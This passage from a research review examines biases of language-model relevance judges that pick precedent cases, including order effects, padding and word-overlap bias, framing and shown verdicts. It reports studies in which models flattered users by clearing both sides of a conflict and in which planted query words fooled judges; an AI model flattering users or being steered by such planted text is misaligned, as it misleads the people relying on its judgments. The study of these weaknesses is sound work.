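A relevance judge normally rejects most candidates, so in a shared conversation it would usually have given a long run of "no" answers before reaching a case far down the list. Temkit found that negative histories had about 1.5 times the effect of positive ones, which makes such a run more of a problem.

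Judging each case in a separate call removes both problems because the judge sees no other cases. Separate calls used to be much more expensive than a single prompt, since every call repeats the instructions and the new prompt. Many providers now store a repeated opening (a cached prefix) and charge about a tenth of the normal price to read it again. Suppose the shared text has 1,000 tokens and each of 15 cases has 200. Separate calls cost the same as 18,000 ordinary input tokens without a cache and 4,500 with one, compared with 4,000 for a single prompt containing all 15 cases. These figures exclude the model's answers and the one-time cost of storing the prefix. Xie and Alanwar note that the shared text has to come first for caching to work, and that some services only cache openings of at least several thousand tokens.

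Separate calls may also be worthwhile when the judge must answer several questions about one case. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), asking models to assess several criteria in one prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Consistency across repeats of the same call also fell in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two models became more likely to mark a criterion as met. This is another reason to assess the distinctions between two cases one by one.

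The drawback, as with any pointwise judge, is that the model can't compare the cases. A system that needs to compare them has to show several cases together and deal with order effects in some other way.

### Averaging over several orders

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the list, ask again, and combine the answers. Tang and colleagues call their version permutation self-consistency. It shuffles the candidates several times, has the model rank each shuffled list, and looks for the ranking that differs least overall from the results. The difference between two rankings is the number of pairs of candidates they put in opposite orders.

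Suppose a judge ranks the invented cases for the worried parent in three different orders.

| Order shown | Judge's ranking |
|---|---|
| D, A, C, B | D, C, A, B |
| C, B, D, A | C, D, B, A |
| B, C, A, D | C, B, D, A |

For each pair of cases, the software counts how many rankings place each case higher. Case C, the request to track a 16-year-old, beats D by 2 to 1 and beats both A and B by 3 to 0. D beats A by 3 to 0 and B by 2 to 1, and B beats A by 2 to 1. The combined ranking is therefore C, D, B, A. It differs from the first ranking on two pairs, from the second on none and from the third on one, for a total of three, which is lower than the total for any other ranking.

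If the system had used only the first order, where D is at the top as the search might have placed it, and followed the highest-ranked case, it would have declined the parent's request. With the combined ranking, it gives conditional help. The combined ranking doesn't show how many of the cases govern, but the software could estimate this by counting how often the judge accepts each case and keeping those accepted in most of the orders.

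Tang and colleagues used 20 shuffles. On two standard tests in which GPT-4 ranked 20 passages at once, shuffling raised its score from 60.9 to 64.9 and from 57.8 to 62.5. GPT-3.5 gained only 0.5 and 2 points. Across their experiments, five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement from 20. All the calls can run at once, so extra shuffles mostly add expense rather than time.

Averaging makes rankings steadier, but they still vary. When Bito and colleagues combined three shuffled rankings, the average tau between results on the film data rose from 0.58–0.64 to 0.72–0.75. Another method, which picks the best candidate, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats, reached 0.76–0.83 but needed 25 sequential calls for 25 candidates.

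A third method estimated how position distorted the model's first choice and corrected for it. It gave items in every position a more equal chance of reaching the top five and was the best at getting a relevant item there. But when the same list was shown in different orders, the resulting rankings were almost unrelated, with a tau below 0.13. A method can apparently reduce position bias on average and still rank any particular list unpredictably.

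Majority voting also stabilizes yes-or-no decisions only slowly. Xie and Alanwar found that 52% to 60% of the changes in decisions between groups remained after majority votes over nine orders. This is partly because reordering a group doesn't change which items are in it. In a case base, the cases shown with a candidate change whenever a user phrases a request differently or the community adds a case. But even if the other items in a group had no effect, Xie and Alanwar's statistical model predicts that nine votes would leave more than 40% of the changes, because a vote ignores how close each score was to the threshold.

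### Removing the bias from the model

Developers with access to a model's internals can prevent candidates from influencing one another. A model normally processes each word in light of everything before it, but developers can block this between candidates and number each candidate's words as though that candidate came first, so that the model encodes every case separately. Ren and colleagues score each passage in isolation this way, and in training they use those scores to correct the ones the model gives when it compares a list. Complete separation lets the judge give the same results in any order with a single pass, but Frohmann and colleagues point out that it also restricts comparison between candidates, which was the reason for showing them together.

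Training can reduce the bias while still letting the model compare passages. Qiao and colleagues rotated the training lists so that every passage appeared in many positions. They also measured how often the model moved a passage from each input position to each output position, and gave the overused moves less weight in training. Training took about seven hours on four graphics processors. On one test set, a single pass by their model always beat the combined result of 20 shuffled passes by First, an older reranker, and on another it did so in 17 of 20 runs. The model did slightly worse than some older models when the relevant passage was already near the top, and the researchers tested it only with 20 passages at a time.

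Frohmann and colleagues show the model the same candidates in two orders during training and penalize differences between the scores. For one candidate with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, their average $\bar{s}$ and a target score $y$, the quantity to minimize is

$$(s_1 - y)^2 + \lambda \cdot \frac{(s_1 - \bar{s})^2 + (s_2 - \bar{s})^2}{2}$$

The first part keeps the score close to the target, and the second makes it consistent. $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. After this training, one pass gave more stable selections than the average of ten passes by an untrained model, though order effects were reduced rather than eliminated. The method roughly doubles the computation for each training step but adds none when the model is used.

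### Stable but wrong answers

None of these methods makes the judge better at identifying which cases should govern. Frohmann and colleagues found that without the first part of their formula, the model became consistent but its scores no longer reflected relevance. Giving every candidate the same score, for example, would satisfy the second part perfectly. The target $y$ also usually comes from the model's own earlier judgment, so the training mostly stabilizes its existing judgments.

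Tang and colleagues prove that their combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, but the proof assumes that the model always orders some of the candidates correctly and places the others at random. A judge that overvalues shared wording makes systematic mistakes. It might put D above C in all three orders of the example. The combined ranking would then put D above C with no disagreement, and increasing the number of shuffles to twenty would only make the mistake look more certain.

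Judging cases separately doesn't guarantee better answers than judging them in groups. Xie and Alanwar compared verdicts on items judged alone with majority votes over 15 random groups. Where the two differed, the majority votes matched the human label more often than the separate verdicts in four of ten combinations of model and task.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports two measures for judges that compare pairs in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge makes the same choice both times, and consistent accuracy is the share for which it is right both times. If a judge chose the same case both times in 90 of 100 pairs, and that case was the right one in 70 of them, its consistency would be 90% and its consistent accuracy 70%. A community can measure consistency on any new prompt by swapping the cases and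 asking the judge again. To measure consistent accuracy, it also needs people to decide which case in each pair is the better precedent.

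## Length, shared wording and framing

A relevance judge can also change its selection when only the wording of a text changes and the list order stays fixed. If the rewording changes no relevant fact, the selection should stay the same. Wording varies because stored cases come from different people and may be terse or rambling, and because users often phrase a new prompt with a particular answer in mind.

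### Padding and fuller facts

Verbosity bias, a preference for longer text that adds nothing relevant, is easy to confuse with a justified preference for more complete facts. If one version of case C mentions that the 16-year-old threatens to run away and another leaves this out, the judge is right to rely more on the longer version, because the threat may be why the community agreed to help. If the longer version only adds the model of the phone and what the family had for dinner, the judge should treat both versions alike.

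*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for content by padding some texts with filler and shortening other, complete texts. Both preferences would lead a judge to choose the complete text over the shortened one, but only a preference for length would lead it to choose the padded text. Three of the five judges preferred padded answers, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. The same three chose the complete answer over the shortened one 88% to 100% of the time, so a judge can recognize missing content and still favor filler. Claude slightly preferred unpadded answers, at −0.12, and chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

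Those judges compared answers for quality, as in most research on verbosity bias. A relevance judge has a different task, so a preference for long answers may not carry over.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested relevance judgments. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and expand passages from two standard search tests, and kept only the rewrites that Gemini judged to mean the same as the original. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then scored each version's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3.

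Shortening passages consistently lowered their scores. Expanding them raised low scores but sometimes lowered high ones. Rewriting sentences in the active or passive voice made no systematic difference. Extra length therefore mainly helped weak candidates, which are the ones a judge of precedents most needs to reject. Some of the lower scores for short versions may be correct, though, because a summary can lose a detail relevant to the query, and the same model wrote and checked the summaries.

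### Words in common with the new prompt

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) compared nine models with human assessors on about 4,200 search results. They noticed that passages the models wrongly accepted often repeated the query's words without answering it. The passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, while those it correctly rejected contained 69%.

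To test whether the query's words alone caused the errors, the researchers inserted the query into passages of 100 random English words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. It made this mistake less often when the query's words were scattered through the passage than when the query was inserted whole. GPT-4o mostly avoided the mistake.

The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected. This generally caused larger errors, probably because search engines had returned these passages for the same queries, so they were already close to the topic. A case base is full of similar cases, which are close to the topic of a new prompt but don't govern it. The simplest prompt agreed well with people overall, as measured by Cohen's kappa, but was much easier to fool than the others.

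Yu and colleagues separated the effect of shared words from that of shared meaning. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one of three versions of the sentence answered the question without using its words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger. The second mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words that appear together, which doesn't answer the question. The third was the query itself.

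The real answer in different words usually scored 1 or 2, and rarely 3. The useless sentence also raised scores. Gemma's rose to about the same level as with the real answer, while Qwen's mostly stayed at 0. Adding only the query led Gemma to rate most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant, but Mistral and Qwen were much less affected. When the models gave yes-or-no labels, their average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong answers, so it didn't help identify errors.

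These experiments used small or old models, and a current frontier model would probably do better. But the results are consistent with the worry that a judge will pick case D, about a partner's messages, because it uses the same words as the parent, even though there is a stronger argument that case C governs.

### Rerankers on ordinary texts

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness without planting any words. They compared six rerankers with BM25, an old formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query, on three datasets. Natural Questions pairs search questions with Wikipedia passages, LitQA2 asks about scientific papers, and DRUID pairs fact-checked claims with possible evidence from the web. The numbers are the share of queries for which the top choice was a correct passage.

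| Reranker | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Cohere | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| BGE | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Jina turbo | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Jina base | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

On Natural Questions, GPT-4o was far better than word matching. On DRUID, whose messy web texts probably most resemble a case base, it led by only seven points. All six rerankers' top choices on DRUID also agreed with BM25's scores more often than with the human labels. The GPT-4o models probably did poorly on LitQA2 because of limits on how much text they could process.

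To find the difficult queries, Hagström and colleagues calculated a gap for each one. If $S(q, p)$ is the similarity between query $q$ and passage $p$, the gap is

$$G = \max_{p \,\text{correct}} S(q, p) \; - \max_{p \,\text{incorrect}} S(q, p)$$

A negative gap means that some wrong passage resembles the query more than any correct one. If C governs the parent's request and has a word similarity of 0.3 to it, while D doesn't govern it but has a similarity of 0.7, the gap is −0.4. The rerankers made many of their mistakes on queries with very low gaps, partly because of misleading words and partly because some of the correct passages were hard to understand outside their original page.

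A community can calculate the same gap for its own test prompts and report the judge's accuracy separately for the prompts where the gap is negative. Word matching always ranks a wrong case first on these prompts, so a judge that fails on them adds little to a simple word search.

Task-specific instructions also helped. When Hagström and colleagues adapted the prompt to fact-checking, GPT-4o's score on DRUID rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and its choices then matched the human labels more often than BM25's scores. Defining relevance for the task apparently makes a judge rely less on shared words. Chen and Zhang's prompt, which accepted any past comment with "some similarities", gave their judge little such guidance.

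### When entries vary in length and style

A case base like the one Feng and colleagues built mixes posts from a public forum with variants written by a model, and the two may differ in length. If length also correlates with the verdict, a bias toward long entries becomes a bias toward one verdict. For example, people who expect a refusal may explain themselves at length, so the requests the community agreed to help with may tend to be longer.

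Suppose six long candidate cases have the verdict "helped", six short ones have the verdict "declined", and all 12 are equally relevant. A judge that accepts 70% of the long cases and 50% of the short ones will produce an average of 4.2 votes for helping and 3 for declining. Nobody reading the accepted cases would see anything wrong, because each is a reasonable precedent.

Long entries also contain more words that can match the new prompt, so the biases toward length and shared wording can add up. Near-identical variants of a case differ in only one clause, such as whether an ad provider passes user data on. A judge that goes by wording will accept both variants or neither. If it accepts both and they have opposite verdicts, their votes cancel out, and the fact that should have decided the matter has no influence.

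### Rewriting entries as short fact statements

One remedy is to rewrite every entry in the case base as a short statement of facts in a standard format. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this can work. GPT-4o summarized search results in about 80 or 120 tokens, and two models judged relevance from either the summary or the full text. On two of the three collections, most texts were already so short that summarizing barely shortened them. The third collection, with an average of 363 tokens per text, is therefore the best test of the three.

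There, GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors on yes-or-no relevance (kappa) was 0.396 with full texts and 0.397 with 80-token summaries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered kappa from 0.381 to 0.101. A community that uses a small model as its judge could therefore make its relevance judgments much less reliable by normalizing its entries.

Even GPT-4o's labels changed, although its agreement with people didn't. It labeled 21% of the full texts irrelevant but 26% of the short summaries, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that shorter versions get lower scores. The assessors had labeled 37% irrelevant, so the shift happened to bring GPT-4o's share closer to theirs.

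The main objection is that a summary can drop a decisive fact. GPT-4o wrote these summaries without seeing the search query, and whoever normalizes a stored case can't see the prompts it will later be compared with. A fact that looks incidental when the case is read alone may be the one that distinguishes it from a future request. If this happened in one case out of 50, an average such as kappa would hardly change.

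A statement that omits a fact in favor of helping makes the precedent too broad. If the statement for case C becomes "a parent wants to track a 16-year-old", without the threat to run away, C becomes a precedent for tracking any teenager, including one in no danger. Omitting a fact that weighed against helping, such as the teenager's strong objection, makes the precedent too narrow. A later request that mentions an objection will then seem to raise something new, and the judge may reject a case that should govern.

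A fixed list of questions would reduce this risk. Feng and colleagues' experts already named the details that swayed them, so each statement could cover the relevant ones and note any that the original text doesn't specify. The system could also keep the original text for the judge to read before finally accepting a case.

The padding test then needs only a small change. Testers add filler to a stored case, which should not change the judge's decision. Separately, they delete a fact that the community considers decisive, which should change the decision if that fact was the reason for it. They need both edits because a judge that accepts every case would pass the filler test.

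### The parent's request told four ways

A system could normalize the new prompt as well, but the model would start from an account written by someone who wants a particular answer. Framing sensitivity means that the judge's choice changes when the same facts are told differently. Here are four versions of the parent's request.

| | Neutral words | Emotive words |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's side | Other students are bullying my 15-year-old daughter. I want to read her private messages without telling her. Can you help? | Bullies are tormenting my 15-year-old girl and I'm sick with worry. I have to see her private messages, without her knowing, so I can protect her. Please help. |
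| Daughter's side | Other students are bullying a 15-year-old girl. Her parent wants to read her private messages without telling her, and asks for help. | Bullies are already tormenting a 15-year-old girl. Now her own parent wants to spy on her private messages behind her back, and asks for help. |

The age, the bullying, the secrecy and the request are the same in all four versions. But the parent's emotive version is about protection, which might lead a judge to cases B and C, where parents wanted controls on a tablet or tracking for a runaway. The daughter's emotive version is about spying, which might lead it to C and D. The wording can also affect the earlier search, because the system computes a new vector for each version and may retrieve different candidates.

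The daughter's versions use the third person because, if she told the story herself, she would already know about the plan and the reading would no longer be secret. Changing the narrator often changes a fact as well, so anyone who writes such tests has to check for this.

### Which changes carry moral information

A judge should respond to some changes in wording because they change the facts of the case. "Tormenting" suggests worse treatment than "bullying", and the degree of danger affects whether the parent should read the messages. "Sick with worry" describes the parent's feelings but adds little about the daughter's situation. "Spy" and "behind her back" express disapproval of the plan without adding facts, since the neutral version already mentions that she won't be told. A fair emotive version should therefore keep the severity of the bullying the same. Possessive pronouns and words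 for feelings do this, but "tormenting" arguably doesn't.

Psychology identifies factors that affect people's moral judgments but doesn't settle which ones should count. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people's views of what is permissible shift with how outcomes are framed, how emotionally striking a situation is, how close the people involved are to each other, and how directly someone acts. The relationship between the people is a real difference between a parent's request and a partner's. But a community might regard the influence of emotional impact as a mistake that its judge shouldn't copy.

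van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, draw a useful line between edits that preserve a dilemma and edits that add to it. Moving a sentence into the third person preserves it. Adding "They've done this kind of thing before" gives evidence of a pattern, so a new verdict may be reasonable. Adding that everyone the narrator talked to agrees is somewhere in between, because other people's opinions are weak evidence, especially when the narrator chose whom to ask.

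When it is unclear whether an edit matters, a community can show each version to different members. If they choose different precedents for the two versions, the edit may have changed something they care about, and it would be unfair to count it as an error when the model does the same.

### Changing the narrator

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 personal conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one kept the core conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then decided who was at fault.

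| Change to the text | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |

When the models judged the original texts three times, the answers varied for 8.3% of the conflicts on average. Small edits therefore had no visible effect beyond chance, but telling the story in the third person clearly did, changing 27.3% of the verdicts.

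The narrator's perspective may account for only part of this, because the rewrites also removed the forum's own vocabulary and the researchers adapted the instructions to each format. In a separate test on 100 unaltered conflicts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of the verdicts, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

Wording meant to persuade the models sometimes had the opposite effect. In one conflict, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which had often made her anxious. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, three of the four blamed him.

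Verdicts of "no one at fault" changed in 54% of the tests, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. If case selection behaves similarly, framing will matter most for requests that leave reasonable people torn, which are also the requests where a community most needs precedents.

### Both sides of the same conflict

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) comes closest to the contrast between parent and daughter. It uses 1,000 pairs from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for models' tendency to protect a user's self-image. Each pair tells one conflict from both sides. In one version of a conflict, a 15-year-old is angry that a mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks about going out for "a much-needed night" with coworkers.

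The models were asked whether the narrator was at fault. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model told both narrators they were not at fault, first through the API, which other software uses, and then through the company's chat website.

| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

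A relevance judge would normally run through an API, so the first column matters more here, and its values vary greatly between models. Chance can't explain most of these results, because when Klem and Peters repeated the website test three times, 91.4% of the outcomes were the same in all three runs.

The models, however, had only two permitted answers. A model that found nobody at fault would have to clear both narrators, and the test would count that consistent opinion as flattery. The two versions also differ in more than perspective, because one stresses "drinks at a sports bar" and the other a night with coworkers.

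### Changing the values in the story

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to measure the effect of framing separately from ordinary instability. Their benchmark has about 24,000 scenarios on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, each with two possible decisions. They compared framed versions of the scenarios with plain paraphrases, which change the wording without pushing toward either decision. The comparison included three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

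| Type of framing | Decisions changed by framing | Decisions changed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing certain values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Stressing short- or long-term effects | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Vivid wording | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Stressing different values changed decisions 15 to 26 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, depending on the model. Vivid wording changed them no more often than paraphrasing. In the worried parent's case, this suggests that "protect" and "spy", which bring in different values, may matter more than dramatic language. Hwang and colleagues report that the patterns also hold for larger and closed models.

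The effect of values is probably somewhat overstated. The researchers wrote each framing to favor the decision the model had rejected, so the numbers measure the effect of deliberate pressure rather than the average effect of a user's choice of words. Some rewrites also arguably change the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that raises an open debate, which removes the information that the post is harmful.

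Such problems are hard to detect by looking inside the model, because an active "moral feature" is poor evidence that a judge has detected the morally important fact. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) found that the internal features that separated moral from neutral prompts in open models responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about. Other components, which affected the verdict, worked in much the same way for moral questions as for questions of prudence or etiquette.

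### From verdicts to the choice of cases

These framing experiments all measured verdicts or decisions. No model was asked to choose precedents, so any conclusion about case selection is indirect.

The effect could be smaller for a relevance judge. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were more agreeable or noncommittal about the same acts when replying to the person involved than when evaluating the acts independently. A relevance judge compares two texts and doesn't reply to the parent, which should remove some of the pressure to please.

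But shared wording could also lead a judge to choose different cases for the two versions, even if flattery doesn't affect it. If the parent writes "spy" and a stored case also contains "spy", the retelling shares more words with that case, and the experiments on relevance labels show that this alone can make a text seem more relevant.

*Out of Style* (2025) varied the formality, politeness, readability and spelling of queries and measured whether the right passages still appeared among the top results after reranking. This task is closer to selecting cases than judging a family quarrel is, but its questions are factual, so the correct passages don't depend on anyone's sympathies. A direct test would combine the two designs by giving a model the same moral request in several framings and having it choose from a fixed list of stored cases each time.

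### Measuring overlap

For such a test, a community needs a measure of how much two selections differ. A simple one divides the number of cases in both sets by the number of cases in either:

$$J(S_1, S_2) = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

If the judge selects {B, C} for the parent's version and {C, D} for the daughter's, the sets share one case, C, out of three in total, so the overlap is one third. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. The formula is undefined if the judge rejects every case both times, and it makes sense to count that as 1.

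Whether an overlap of one third shows agreement depends on how many cases there were to choose from. Two random selections of two cases out of four overlap by 0.39 on average, so the judge in this example was no more consistent than chance. For two random selections of three cases out of 15, the average is only about 0.13.

As with order effects, testers also need to compare the score with repeated runs on identical text. If they run each of two versions five times, they get ten pairs of selections within each version and 25 pairs across the two. If the average overlap is 0.9 within versions and 0.55 across them, the difference of 0.35 is due to the rewording. If both averages were 0.55, the judge would be unreliable, but the test would show no effect of framing.

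Hwang and colleagues found that ordinary rewording also changed many decisions, which is a reason to add a neutral paraphrase. If the paraphrase and the original overlap by 0.8 in the same example, general sensitivity to wording accounts for 0.1 of the drop and framing for the other 0.25. The paraphrase is especially important when the developers have turned off the model's randomness, because repeated runs will then agree almost perfectly and every later change will look like an effect of framing.

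Testers have to keep the instructions, the list of candidates and their order the same throughout, or the effects of these will mix with those of the wording. They can then repeat the test with a fresh search for each version to see how much the whole system's output changes. They can also reword the question to the judge. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) audits with negation because the correct effect of adding "not" is known in advance. A judge that answers yes when asked whether case D governs should answer no when asked whether D fails to govern.

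The overlap score counts every replaced case equally, but some replacements affect the decision more than others. Replacing B with another case in which the community helped a parent lowers the score but may not change the decision, while replacing B with D removes a vote for helping and adds one for declining. Testers should therefore also count how often the retelling changes the final decision.

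## Showing the recorded verdict to the judge

When a relevance judge compares a stored case with a new prompt, it may or may not be shown how the community decided that case. Chen and Zhang include the past decision in their selection prompt. A judge that sees the decision and already leans toward one outcome might accept the cases that support it and find reasons to reject the others. Each choice could look defensible on its own. Suppose the judge leans toward refusing the parent who wants to read a bullied 15-year-old's messages. It could accept case D, the partner's messages, because the verdict is "declined", and reject case C, the 16-year-old, by arguing that tracking a teenager isn't the same as reading messages.

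People do something like this. In Braman and Nelson's *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (2007), undergraduates and law students read a mock newspaper article about a discrimination dispute and a precedent. They were more likely to find the precedent analogous when its outcome supported their policy views. The effect was clearest for moderately similar cases, and legal training didn't appear to reduce it. Most candidates are also moderately similar to the new prompt, because the search has already left out unrelated cases.

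A verdict might also influence a judge that has no preference, simply by making one answer look settled.

### Changing verdicts and facts separately

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues published an experiment on how past cases affect a model's decisions. Some indexes list the same paper as *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. The team paraphrased nine public policies as five or six numbered criteria each. The policies included Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax agency's rules for waiving penalties. One researcher wrote 310 requests meant to be close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without past cases, and the team kept the 65 that it approved one, two or three times.

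One customer asks Steam, an online game store, to refund a game because an update removed the cooperative mode advertised on the store page. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds only for games played for less than two hours and leaves other requests to the reviewer's discretion.

The model received each request with three precedents, near-copies of the request with one to five details changed. One set of precedents had facts that support approval, such as less than two hours of play. The other had facts that support denial, such as a purchase 200 days ago and 120 hours of play. Each set appeared with three "approve" verdicts, three "deny" verdicts or no verdicts. The request, the policy and the instruction to decide by the policy's criteria stayed the same.

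The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request. Without any precedents, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded verdicts | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The label effect is the average difference between the "approve" and "deny" rows:

$$\frac{(44.1 - 5.6) + (73.6 - 28.7)}{2} = 41.7 \text{ points}$$

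DeepSeek judged the Steam request using the precedents that support denial. It approved the request in none of six tries when the verdicts on those precedents were "deny", and in all six when they were "approve". One of its explanations cited "similar past cases".

The facts had the opposite effect. Without verdicts, precedents that support approval led to 26.2 points fewer approvals than precedents that support denial. Although the system is meant to encourage consistency, DeepSeek approved the new request 44.1% of the time when given three approvals that were correct under the policy, compared with 55.1% when given no precedents.

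Yao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and wrote policies for six fictional organizations that no model could have seen in training.

| Model | Label effect, fictional policies | Label effect, public policies | Facts effect, public policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +53.7 | +41.7 | −26.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +31.2 | +32.7 | −21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +30.9 | not tested | not tested |

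The requests were close calls for DeepSeek, but many weren't for the other models. Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 public-policy requests the same way in all six tries, yet its label effect on those 45 was still 27.2 points. Letting DeepSeek think before answering reduced its label effect on the fictional policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Thinking also made it much stricter without precedents, which may explain part of the reduction.

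"Deny" verdicts seem to have had more influence than "approve" verdicts. Compared with the same precedents without verdicts, "approve" raised DeepSeek's approvals by 11 to 14 points, while "deny" lowered them by 28 to 31. The imbalance was much larger in an older moderation system, described in *Class-RAG* (2024). When researchers swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on the examples the system retrieved, it changed its answer to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe items, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute this to the safety training of the underlying Llama 3 model. A community's recorded verdicts may therefore have little effect when they permit something the model has learned to refuse.

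### Why the facts had the opposite effect

The model may learn from the precedents what the new request lacks. Next to three customers who played for less than two hours, three hours of play stands out. Or it may have a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard for the next case, as in threshold priming. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of the effect came from the stronger precedents. In a later run, they lowered approvals by 22.3 points compared with a search that returned no cases, while the weaker precedents raised them by 6.7 points, which could be chance.

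The facts effect might be harmless if it corrected decisions that were too generous. To check this, three people judged 40 of the requests using only the written policies and agreed on a final answer for each. They would have approved 19, denied 20 and asked for more information on one. The facts effect was −24.6 points on the requests they would have approved and −23.3 on those they would have denied, so it also moved decisions away from the human answer. Because there were so few requests, the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 25 points either way.

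### Precedents made for a different request

Yao and colleagues then gave DeepSeek precedents made for another request under the same policy. These covered the same general subject but were no longer near-copies.

| Precedents made for | Label effect | Facts effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same request | +42.7 | −29.0 |
| A different request | +9.0 | −22.3 |

The label effect fell from about 43 points to 9, and the data are consistent with no remaining effect. The facts effect also shrank, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

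This suggests that the model has an implicit sense of relevance. It wasn't told to treat the two kinds of precedent differently, yet it gave the verdicts of the near-copies almost five times as much weight. That is roughly what a good judge should do, but the model may have been responding only to how alike the texts looked, and a near-copy can differ from the request in the fact that decides the matter. The two kinds of precedent also differed in their facts and in the rules they relied on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

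DeepSeek largely ignored the verdicts of the less similar cases, but their facts still changed its decisions. This is a reason to filter out poor precedents before the deciding model sees them, rather than rely on the model to ignore them.

### Deciding the stored cases again

If recorded verdicts are this influential, a wrong one can spread to new decisions. Yao and colleagues tried having a second model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, then showing the judge that decision instead of the stored verdict. To test this, they reversed a random quarter of the verdicts in a collection and aimed to remove at least 70% of the resulting shift. Four versions removed an estimated 31% to 50%, but for each the true reduction could have been zero.

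The score also counted shifts caused by the second model's own mistakes. In an additional analysis that measured only movement toward the reversed verdicts, deciding the cases again reduced the shift from 18.3 points to between −2.0 and 5.9. Leaving out the verdicts did about as well, at 2.9 points, and did worse only when the errors were concentrated in the cases that the search ranked highest.

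The remedy suits refund rules, where there is a policy to check the answer against. But a community may have recorded its verdict on case C because no written principle settled the question. A model that decides C again would replace the community's judgment with its own, which the case base is supposed to prevent.

### Decisions and selections

The study measured only the models' decisions. Either the researchers or a keyword search chose the precedents, and no model had to say which ones were relevant. The results show that a recorded verdict can strongly influence a model that reads it, which makes biased selection more plausible. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated war crimes appeal, where precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. But neither study shows that a relevance judge would accept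 or reject a case because of its verdict.

Selections can also change a great deal while decisions stay almost the same. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested a fact-checking system based on Llama 3.1. Biased prompts changed about half of the documents it retrieved but shifted its final verdicts by no more than 4%. Checking only the verdicts would not have revealed the bias in the evidence. A system that counts selected verdicts as votes has no later step to correct a biased selection, so its testers need to examine the selections.

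### What the verdict tells the judge

The best argument for showing the verdict is that the verdict determines which differences between two cases matter. In the factor model's worked pair, the missing factor p2 is a distinction if the plaintiff won the stored case, but there are no distinctions if the defendant won. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) explicitly counts a difference against a precedent only if it weakens the side that relies on that precedent.

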